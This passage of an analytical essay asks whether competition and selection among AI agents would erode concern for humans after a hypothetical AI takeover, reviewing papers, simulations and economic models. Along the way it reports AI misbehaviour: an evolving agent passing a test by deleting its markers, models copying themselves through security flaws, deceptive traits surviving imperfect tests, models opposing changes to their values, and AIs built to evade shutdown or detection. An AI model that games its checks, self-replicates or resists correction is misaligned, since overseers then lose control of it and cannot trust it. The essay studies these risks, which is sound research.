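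The defence works only if parents can tell what their successors want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even humans who fully control AI breeding will have to judge complex systems by their behavior, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. An AI might understand its successor better than humans would, but tests can fail for AIs too. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One descendant got a perfect score on a test meant to catch agents reporting tool use that never happened, by removing the markers the test relied on.

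A competing lineage with looser rules about goals already has an advantage, and designing its successors adds to it. It can choose any design it can think of, while a faithful lineage has to rule some out. The faithful lineage loses nothing if the designs that expand fastest have goals it would accept.

The advantage of looser rules may not last. In Harris's model, when fitness has an upper limit, the locked copies eventually take over the whole population, because further changes bring less and less improvement and can still make a successor worse. Programs that never change their goals would then win, but they would preserve the goals that came with the fastest-growing designs. A lineage that locked in its concern for humans early would be among the winners only if no reachable design without that concern grew faster.

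## The argument that natural selection makes AIs selfish, and the comparison with domestication

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would make the most influential AIs selfish, because AIs without concern for humans would usually have the advantage. He and his critics were writing about AIs that humans still build and own, so several points on both sides no longer apply once AIs have taken over.

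### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AIs will differ, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread faster than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, which AI development does not provide.
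4. The most influential AIs will therefore put their own spread before human interests.

Hendrycks supports the first step by arguing that a group of specialists outperforms a group of identical agents, and that varied groups make better decisions. He thinks AIs might keep humans around for variety at first, but that humans would eventually stop improving the group's decisions, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults does not improve its verdicts.

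To illustrate the second step, Hendrycks imagines that one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI may obey the law nearly all the time, but it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable, and other companies copy what works. An AI that is hard to switch off has a similar advantage, because owners are quicker to shut down an AI they can do without. Neither AI has to want to survive to gain these advantages. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks points to the move from rule-based programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. That history is evidence that developers give up transparency for performance, but not that AIs that harm humans spread faster than others.

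The third step relies on examples from biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would lose out to one that made them kill other males' cubs. Hendrycks defines selfish behavior very broadly, as behavior that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. He says that an AI that takes over someone's job often behaves selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems.

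Hendrycks's argument applies even if some developers build altruistic AIs, because he expects less altruistic AIs from other developers to outcompete them.

### Breeding for docility

In their 2025 paper *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a textbook case, offspring differ from their parents in many small ways, inherit their traits accurately from one or two parents, and succeed or fail because of those traits. Other cases have only some of these features. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear moment of birth, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

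Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from a textbook case of natural selection. Designers can foresee some effects of their changes and make large leaps, whereas mutation is blind. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, so lines of descent mix and natural selection "loses traction".

But borrowing can also speed up the spread of a dangerous trait, as it does with antibiotic resistance in bacteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that an AI could work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Borrowing makes it matter less which lineage wins, but if AIs borrow whatever makes their neighbors grow fastest, those traits still spread.

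The stronger part of Boudry and Friederich's reply is the comparison with domestication. Dogs have competed to reproduce for thousands of years, but humans decided which dogs bred and tended not to breed those that bit their owners, so competition made dogs tamer. Dog genes are still "selfish" in the biologist's sense that the genes most common today are the ones that spread best, but this doesn't make the dogs selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that companies competing for customers could likewise favour AIs that are docile and obedient. But they concede that if superintelligent AIs ever "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, the danger to human societies could be grave.

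Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why animals have drives. A living thing must keep repairing and feeding itself or die, so natural selection has equipped animals with internal checks that respond to threats before they become fatal. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, before the poison can kill it. A language model has no such checks and stops if the electricity fails. Users favour it for being useful to them. Heylighen considers this usefulness the opposite of selfishness, but he worries that the model may flatter its users.

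This description fits a chatbot better than an agent that works for days. The agent that handed its work to a successor before the attack on Hugging Face was only keeping a task going, which falls well short of an animal's drive to stay alive. But it did act to cope with a shortage of resources.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*PNAS*, April 2026), divides the possibilities into two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that this matches the distinction he and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral AIs.

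The PNAS paper cites genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s, as an example of the breeder scenario. A program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them by a standard that a human sets, and makes altered copies of the best.

For the ecosystem scenario, the paper cites Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody scored them. Ray began with a program of 80 instructions. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbor's instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit these parasites. No one had designed parasitism into the system. It arose because programs that used a neighbor's code had less of their own to copy.

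According to the paper, current AI development is edging towards the second scenario. It cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that which agents reproduce depends largely on how they perform on two sets of coding problems chosen by humans. He is right that this makes the system a form of breeding. But breeding selects for what the tests measure, which may differ from what the breeders want. One agent, for example, cheated on a test by removing the test's markers.

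The two sides also disagree about whether breeding for intelligence is safe. Müller and colleagues note that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not make the animals harder to control. They argue that AI developers, however, breed for cognitive ability, and that humans can control animals only because humans have more of it. Boudry answers that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. His example supports the claim that ability alone doesn't make a system want to escape. But a chess program can't do anything outside the game, so we can't infer much from it about how well humans could contain an agent that had a reason to escape and could write code and break into computers.

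Müller and colleagues also stress that once anyone can download and modify a model, no central breeder exists. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs, and they produced many kinds instead of one aggressive kind. He adds that if criminals breed AIs for fraud, the harm still comes from human purposes. He does accept their warning that any imperfect attempt to wipe out self-replicating AIs would favour those best at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good.

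Boudry published a shorter version of these objections as a letter in PNAS. In their reply in July, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They acknowledged that this ability had not evolved, but argued that it could start uncontrolled evolution. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay protection against irreversible damage. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that the principle leaves out the benefits people lose by giving up a technology. He added that successfully deceiving someone does not affect how widely a deployed model spreads, so its deception serves no interest of its own.

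Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. They mainly disagree about how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot settle this without measurable criteria for when a system becomes able to evolve.

### After the human breeder is gone

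The PNAS paper calls for AI reproduction to stay under central human control. According to an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this control must be "absolute and complete". A takeover ends it by definition. After that, the domestication reply works only if a ruling AI acts as the breeder and decides which copies multiply. Otherwise the ecosystem scenario applies, and so does Boudry and Friederich's concession.

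Even if an AI succeeded in breeding obedient copies of itself, this wouldn't necessarily protect humans. The copies might obey the AI and still harm humans, just as a terrier can obey a farmer and still kill rats. Humans would benefit only if the AI cared about them and chose copies that did too.

If several AIs each breed their own copies, Boudry's point about dogs no longer applies. Dog breeders do not multiply along with their dogs, so a breed that has more puppies doesn't fill the world with people who prefer that breed. But an AI breeder gets its resources from the copies it makes. Suppose ten AI breeders of equal size divide the world. Nine choose copies that set aside some resources for humans, and their populations grow by 5 percent a round. The tenth chooses only for growth, and its population grows by 6 percent. After about 230 rounds, it has as many copies as the other nine combined,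 so natural selection acts on the breeders even though every copy is perfectly domesticated.

Foresight doesn't prevent this either. Boudry and Friederich say the most important difference between AI evolution and textbook evolution is that intelligent agents direct it, and they expect that AIs may one day direct it themselves. A takeover would leave this direction in place. But however carefully AIs plan their successors, those successors will still compete unless someone also controls how fast all the AIs multiply.

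Traits that humans bred into AIs before a takeover might last for a while. A reader commenting on Boudry's post observed that feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves because they descend from domesticated animals. AIs would also have domesticated ancestors, and a lineage that could protect its goals might preserve those traits for a long time. This is less reassuring if the AIs seized power against human wishes, because their domestication would already have failed in an important respect. Boudry thinks that blind selection needs thousands of generations to produce a drive for dominance, but a population that copies itself quickly could go through that many.

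Boudry's reassuring examples from nature also depend on humans still having defenders. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. But both need their victims to live, whereas AIs that run their own power stations and factories might not need humans. Boudry acknowledges that prehistoric humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he sets this exception aside because feral AIs would have to compete with benign, domesticated ones. After a takeover, humans could count on such protection only from AIs that still cared about them.

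Heylighen's argument changes in a similar way. If users make AIs submissive by choosing the most useful ones, AIs without human users are no longer under that pressure. Other AIs might become their customers and favour those that provide cheap electricity or reliable repairs, so an AI could be very useful without doing anything for a human.

### From spreading to harming humans

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people warning of AI catastrophe had no mathematical model of how it would happen. Hendrycks's paper doesn't supply one. It cites the Price equation to justify the conditions for natural selection, but its claim that selection favours selfishness towards humans rests on examples and verbal argument. The 2026 models are more explicit, but each requires an assumption about how an AI's treatment of humans affects its growth.

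A small model shows what this assumption involves. Suppose humans still hold some land, and AIs differ in the fraction *q* of it that they would seize. Let *v* be the extra growth an AI would get from seizing all of it, compared with the best use of the same effort elsewhere. Let *k* be the growth it would lose through fighting, lost trade and retaliation. If all AIs otherwise grow at the same rate *r*, an AI's fitness is *r* + *q*(*v* − *k*), and the selection term of the Price equation becomes

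$$\Delta\bar{q} = \frac{(v-k)\,\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar{f}}$$

Seizing land becomes more common if *v* is greater than *k*, and less common if *v* is smaller. The formula has no term for hatred of humans, or even interest in them, so selection favours harm only when it brings a net benefit.

Indifferent AIs might therefore leave humans alone for a long time. While deserts and asteroids are unclaimed, AIs gain little by fighting over an inhabited valley, so *v* is close to zero and selection favours leaving humans in peace. Once the empty places are full, the valley may be the best land left. If *v* then exceeds *k*, selection begins to favour taking it, even though no AI has become more hostile. Selection for spreading is different from selection for harming humans, but indifference protects humans only while AIs have easier places to expand into.

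The value of *k* includes only losses that fall on the AI doing the harm. If destroying human society deprived every AI of something useful, the loss would lower every AI's growth equally and would not slow the spread of the destructive type. Selection can therefore favour harm that leaves the AIs worse off. In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, humans direct their help to the AIs that have benefited them, so an AI that harms humans loses help that its rivals keep.

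Selection can also favor cooperation, which contradicts the broader claim that it makes AIs selfish towards everyone. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman et al., 2013) describes self-replicating programs that can develop mutually beneficial relationships, as well as parasitism and predation. Under Hamilton's rule in biology, helping relatives spreads when *Rb* > *c*, where *R* is how closely related the two are, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *c* is the cost to the helper. For exact copies competing with unrelated lineages, *R* is 1, so an AI should help a copy whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks warns that selfish individuals can exploit a population of altruists, but this is less of a problem for a lineage that can recognize its own copies.

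This generosity need not extend to humans. Ants cooperate closely within a colony and still kill other insects for food. Humans are not copies of any AI, so their *R* is about zero, and Hamilton's rule gives an AI no reason to help them. Humans could still gain from trade as long as they could offer something that AIs could not provide more cheaply themselves.

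## Experiments that let populations of language-model agents evolve

The dispute over whether competition makes AIs selfish has relied heavily on analogies to lions, dogs and bacteria. Several recent studies instead simulate AI agents, or simplified stand-ins for them, that compete and leave descendants. None simulates a takeover or includes humans who depend on the agents, but they can test narrower claims, such as whether a trait can disappear when nobody selects against it.

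### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated two markets in which agents earned money and could go bankrupt. The populations with random removals, used earlier as an example of drift, were the control group. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

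In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new agent's system prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model received any information about the payment rules. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they could not adjust their behavior to make more money.

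| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

These figures are averages over ten runs. The token market produced agents that answered quickly and were nearly always wrong. Their prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations.

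Selection in the token market was very strong. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. About two agents were replaced per round in both the token market and the control, so higher turnover can't explain why many more lineages died out in the market.

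### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token market even though nobody there paid for wrong answers or lost money by giving right ones. It fell because Sonnet 4.6 does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as high in the control group (0.78), so it comes from the model, not the markets. Biologists call traits that change together for this kind of reason correlated traits.

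The Price equation shows how this works. Suppose an agent's fitness *f* depends only on the number of tokens *t* it writes, and falls by *b* for each one, so that *f* = *c* − *bt*. The covariance between fitness and accuracy *a* is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, a) = \mathrm{Cov}(c - bt,\; a) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(t, a)$$

Selection lowers accuracy even though accuracy does not appear in the formula for fitness, because agents that write more are also more accurate, which makes Cov(*t*, *a*) positive. If offspring inherit both traits, accuracy continues to decline over generations.

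Concern for humans could disappear in the same way. If AIs that deliberate for longer also think more often about how their plans affect people, competition for speed would reduce both the deliberation and the concern. But if the same training made AIs both reliable trading partners and considerate towards humans, competition for reliable partners would preserve the consideration. Such links are hard to predict. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and others in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated ways.

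Concern for humans is in one respect more vulnerable to selection than accuracy was. Accuracy was selected against only because it went along with something that used a lot of resources, whereas an AI that gives land or energy to humans directly leaves less for itself.

### What the control group adds

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but selection can't be credited with the whole rise, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the control group, where removals were random. The control's rise could be due to chance or to a bias in the rewriting model. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compare each market with the control as well as with its own starting point. Both comparisons support an effect of selection on accuracy in both markets and on token use in the token market. They don't support an effect on token use in the accuracy market, where the final difference of 60 tokens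 could easily be chance. The token market provides the stronger evidence, because selection there moved both traits in the opposite direction from the control.

Earlier work lacked this comparison. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donation game and the half of each generation that earned more advised the next generation. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule out bias in how the models rewrote strategies. The same bias could affect any simulation in which a language model edits the agents' principles, including Chassang's farming game.

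### Imitation in small and large groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose earnings depended on what other agents did, unlike the arithmetic agents, which never interacted. They instructed three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to be either collective or selfish, and had them write strategies for three games and then turn each strategy into a computer program.

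In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the group doubles the contributions and divides them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest from a stock that grows back. If they all harvest at the higher of two rates in the first round, nothing is left for the remaining 19 rounds.

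The simulated population had 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In every generation they played four games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared its earnings with one other user's and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50 percent if the two had earned the same, and 52.5 percent if the other user was ahead by a tenth of the possible range. Selection was mild but ran for 2,000 generations. All three models competed in the same population, so the results show which models and attitudes spread.

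| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Most common type | Welfare (0 = worst possible, 100 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) | 65 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) | 57 |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) | 91 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) | 4 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) | 23 |
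| Common pool | 64 | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) | 15 |

Random changes at a low rate kept every type in the population. These changes favoured neither attitude, so without selection the collective share would average 50 percent. In every game with large groups, the share ended well below 50 percent.

Group size matters partly because it changes the payoff from contributing. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Group size also matters, according to Willis and colleagues, because small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective players, who then earn more than most other players. If half the population is collective, a player's three partners in a group of 4 are all collective one time in eight. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are collective is about one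 in nine quintillion.

Agents instructed to be selfish did not always play selfishly. In the small common pool games, welfare reached 91 even though 44 percent of users had a selfish attitude. This was because most of those users ran Gemini, whose selfish strategies also harvested with restraint in groups of four. Stronger selection generally reduced the collective share further, while playing 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference.

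The results for large groups may not apply to an AI population of billions, because the players were anonymous and could not communicate, build reputations or punish anyone, as AIs probably could. Welfare in these games also means only the players' welfare, so AIs could solve all three dilemmas among themselves and still leave nothing for humans.

### Selection by an imperfect test

If a ruling AI tried to breed copies that care about humans, it would have to judge them by some test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens when the test is imperfect. Each simulated model is a list of beliefs, not a language model. Each belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on the test, and a true value, which is how much good it does. Models whose beliefs have higher signals leave more offspring. A belief counts as deceptive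 if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

In the simplest version, signal and value follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, and the starting share of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25 percent when the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 10 percent when ρ is 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. After selection, the share was 35 percent at ρ = 0 and still zero at ρ = 1. So a useless test was worse than no test, since it removed beliefs that looked bad whether or not they were harmful. The strength of selection mainly changed how fast populations reached their final deceptive share, which was between 19 and 21 percent at every strength.

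That result depends on the absence of mutation, because without it selection can only act on the lists of beliefs the population started with. In a later version, which drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters, Eicher let offspring swap some of their beliefs for random ones. Under the strongest selection, average test scores rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value was slightly negative under weak selection (−0.058) and slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083).

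When 10 percent of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 percent. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster also look good and do harm, which makes them deceptive too, so the share was probably above 10 percent from the start and selection did not triple it.

Eicher also tried two ways to improve the testing. Aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Making the test track true value more closely over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the two measures and mutation in pairs, so we don't know whether all three are needed for this result.

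A ruling AI might have much better tests than these. But in the simulation, harmful beliefs gain an advantage only through their test scores. A copy of the ruling AI that stopped caring about humans would also save resources, so if it passed the test undetected, it could grow faster.

### Whether models prefer AIs like themselves

An AI with an expansionist goal would want more AIs like itself. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for this preference in existing models. They asked models thousands of questions of the form "which of these two outcomes would you prefer?" and used the answers to give each outcome a numerical utility. Some outcomes described the AI replicating, with copies that resembled it to varying degrees. They gave each of these outcomes a fitness score, equal to the similarity multiplied by the benefit to reproduction. The correlation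 between a model's utilities and these scores is its "fitness alignment".

Most models had moderate fitness alignment, and some exceeded 50 percent. A correlation of 0.5 means the fitness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in a model's utilities for these outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues call the finding preliminary. The models were from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study measured only their stated preferences and gave them no opportunity to copy themselves.

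The measurement also doesn't distinguish an expansionist from an AI that wants similar AIs around because they would help with its other goals. The preference could even be good for humans, if the AI cares about them and wants successors that do too. A test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the choice that matters. In it, a model has to design its successor and can secretly pass on its own values instead of the ones in its official specification.

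Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. If AIs acted on that opposition, they would try to protect their goals, which the evolving agents in these experiments could not do.

### How much applies after a takeover

The arithmetic market shows that selection can change a population of language-model agents without any of them understanding what is happening. This should also hold after a takeover, since it requires only heritable differences and unequal success. The speed of the change tells us much less about what would happen after a takeover, because agents in the token market went bankrupt within a few rounds, whereas caring about humans might slow an AI's growth by one part in 100,000. By the earlier rule of thumb for when chance outweighs selection, a population of 20 can't reliably reveal a disadvantage smaller than about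 5 percent, and a population of 512 users can't reliably reveal one smaller than about 0.2 percent.

Both populations also had a fixed size, so each new agent had to replace an existing one, which would not be true of AIs spreading into empty territory.

The rules of competition may matter as much as its intensity. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of agents' actions when they competed to survive, even under moderate pressure. When all agents survived and competed only for mates, the attacks stopped. The agents had no instructions about how to behave, so the difference came from how the underlying model responded to each set of rules. AIs after a takeover would likewise know what they were competing for, and could change their behavior long before selection changed their goals.

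What spreads also depends on whom the agents have to satisfy. In the accuracy market, agents survived by being useful to a customer. Heylighen warns that agents selected for growing and copying themselves independently could compete with humans for electricity. Text can also evolve to get itself copied without any market. When Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let language models exchange messages in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, prompts tended to evolve into ones that make the receiving model produce a similar prompt.

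The biggest difference is that the agents could not choose what their successors were like. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote every prompt, and a parent that valued accuracy could not object. If the agents in the token market had been able to insist on exact copies, the most economical founders would still have outlasted the rest, because the 20 founding prompts already differed. Accuracy would probably still have fallen, but no agent could have been terser than the tersest founder.

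## Why cheap copying could bring competition down to subsistence

Unlike the agents in those experiments, AIs that had taken over could keep multiplying as long as they had hardware and energy. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, while a copy of an AI can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it. If the number of agents grows faster than the resources they live on, each agent's income falls until it only just covers running costs. This is Malthusian competition, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population able to outgrow its economy would drive wages down to near subsistence. An AI in that position could give something to humans only by giving up something it needs to keep running.

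### A population that doubles every day

Suppose 1,000 AI agents share a territory that yields a million units of hardware time and energy a day, and each agent needs one unit a day to keep running. Each agent's share is 1,000 units a day, so it could easily spare 100 for humans. If every agent makes one copy a day, there are 1,024,000 agents after ten days, more than the territory can run. Even if new hardware then doubles the yield every year, one day of copying uses up a year's growth. The population therefore doubles once a year too, and each agent still gets only about one unit a day.

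Extra agents also do extra work, which slows the fall. In the standard model that Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses, the wage is proportional to

$$A\,K^{b}L^{a-1}$$

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as machines and factories, and *L* is the number of workers. Because *a* is less than one, more workers mean a lower wage unless capital or technology keeps pace. If *a* is one half, a wage falls to a thousandth of its starting level when the workforce grows a millionfold. At one doubling a day that takes 20 days instead of ten, provided there is enough hardware for all the new agents. If there isn't, they bid up its rent, and their running costs rise to meet their wages.

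Expansion into space would not help for long either. Bostrom points out that even if colonization proceeded at the speed of light, resources would grow only as a power of time, whereas a population that copies itself can grow exponentially. A sphere that has expanded at light speed for a thousand years needs another thousand to reach eight times its volume, while a population that doubles daily grows eightfold in three days.

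Human incomes have risen for two centuries, contrary to Malthus's prediction. Bostrom argues that this is because humans reproduce slowly and most people don't want as many children as possible. AIs would not be limited by slow reproduction, and whether they wanted as many copies as possible would depend on their goals. Competition has also made life harder before without anyone choosing it. As Assadi recounts in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per area of land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory.

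As a population approaches subsistence, a small gift to humans slows an agent's copying more. An agent that earns 2 units a day and needs 1 to run has 1 left for making copies, so giving 0.01 to humans slows its copying by 1 percent. If its income falls to 1.02, the same gift slows its copying by half.

### Wages among copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out how wages would fall among uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered the chance to be copied. She may agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, even if she doesn't particularly want more people like herself. A lender can pay for the copy's computer and be repaid from its wages. If even a few lawyers accept such offers and nobody stops them, they keep copying until the wage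 falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one person.

If tastes stayed the same, wages would stop falling once no capable upload thought another copy worthwhile. Hanson expects tastes to change, because lenders would seek out people willing to live on very little, and copies of those people would fill the market. He expects uploads that copy themselves wildly to become more numerous at first, but later to lose out in both wealth and numbers to lineages that earn the highest long-run return on everything they spend money on, including new skills and any leisure that keeps them productive. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued copies for their own sake could lose to one that invested more patiently. Both would outgrow an AI that gave resources to humans and got nothing back.

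Hanson developed this picture in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in which most emulated minds, or "ems", work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. He told Gizmodo that an em's wage would have to cover its hardware and running costs, its share of training costs, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of job. If ten million copies share a million-dollar training cost, each copy has to earn back only ten cents. Rare talent would therefore do little to prevent low wages, since anyone could hire another copy of the talented worker.

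In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the owners of capital can grow rich while wages collapse. Under cautious assumptions, including computer prices that halve every two years, annual growth in world output rises from 4.3 percent to 45 percent once machines can do all human jobs. Wages fall as fast as computer prices. His equations imply that the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months and output doubles every 18. Humans who own a constant fraction of the capital still get richer, even though there is little demand for their labor.

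After a takeover, the AIs that controlled the hardware would be in the position of these owners. An owner that cared about humans could support them out of its profits, even if every agent working for it earned only its running costs. If other owners reinvested everything, the caring owner would hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth but would not become poor.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom sets out two scenarios in *The Future of Human Evolution*, both in a rich and technically advanced society. In the first, uploads buy parts of their thinking from specialists. One company does their arithmetic, another supplies their language, and eventually a hired module makes their personal decisions. Uploads that keep doing these things for themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, are outcompeted by more efficient ones. The end result could be a network of efficient modules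 that contains no conscious being at all. Bostrom admits that the most efficient arrangement might be a mind much like a human one, if modules only work well when they are tailored to one another, but he sees no strong reason to count on this.

In his second scenario, minds remain conscious but have time only for work. Humans enjoy friendship, games and art because the tendencies behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different environment, the fittest workers might be those that do dull, repetitive tasks without a break.

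Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and keep doing some things for their own sake. For an AI, looking after humans could be one of these things. Eudaemonic agents lose to agents that devote all their resources to fitness if four premises hold: the activities they pursue for their own sake bring in fewer resources than they use up, descendants inherit the tendency to engage in them, some competitors lack that tendency, and nobody changes the rules to compensate.

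The first premise is open to challenge, because animals and people often gain from apparent waste. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and an AI might likewise keep humans in comfort to show that it has resources to spare. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much of value. Many displays evolved to attract mates, which AIs that copy themselves don't need. Auditors could also inspect an agent directly, which would take fewer resources than judging it by its luxuries. Some displays are simply destructive, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed accumulated wealth.

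Bostrom also separates two meanings of "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the other agents would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. A shrinking share would be far less serious for a human population of fixed size, which needs a certain amount of land and energy rather than a percentage. But Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could defend their property forever. Groups that saw defeat coming might also cut back on eudaemonic spending, so humans could lose support well before the AIs that cared about them had begun to lose.

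### The race between the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson describes colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch seeds towards other oases. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it. The colonists choose how long to wait before launching, how many seeds to send, how fast and how far the seeds fly, and how much to put into protecting each one.

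If each generation moves the colony a distance *x* in a time *T*, the lineage advances at a speed of *x*/*T*. The colonists at the front are the ones whose choices give the highest speed that they can keep up:

$$\max\ \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{R}{C\,A}\ \ge\ 1$$

Here *R* is the amount of resources the colony has at launch, *C* is the amount one seed uses, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. The fraction is therefore the average number of new colonies each colony founds.

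Hanson's main result is that each colony at the frontier founds only one new colony. If colonies there could regularly found two, some could instead launch earlier or aim farther, found only one, and pull ahead of the rest. Competition therefore pushes colonies to use any surplus to expand faster. A frontier colony could control a whole star's resources and still have nothing to spare, much like an em on a subsistence wage.

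Suppose a new colony has enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. Seeds fly 50 light-years at half the speed of light, and one in 1,024 survives. The colony has to grow for 100 years before it launches, and the flight takes another 100, so the front advances at a quarter of the speed of light. If a lineage keeps back 1 percent of its resources at every launch, for humans or any other purpose, it needs 53 more days of growth each time. After a million years it is about 180 light-years, or more than three flights, behind lineages that keep nothing back, so its seeds arrive at stars that others have already settled.

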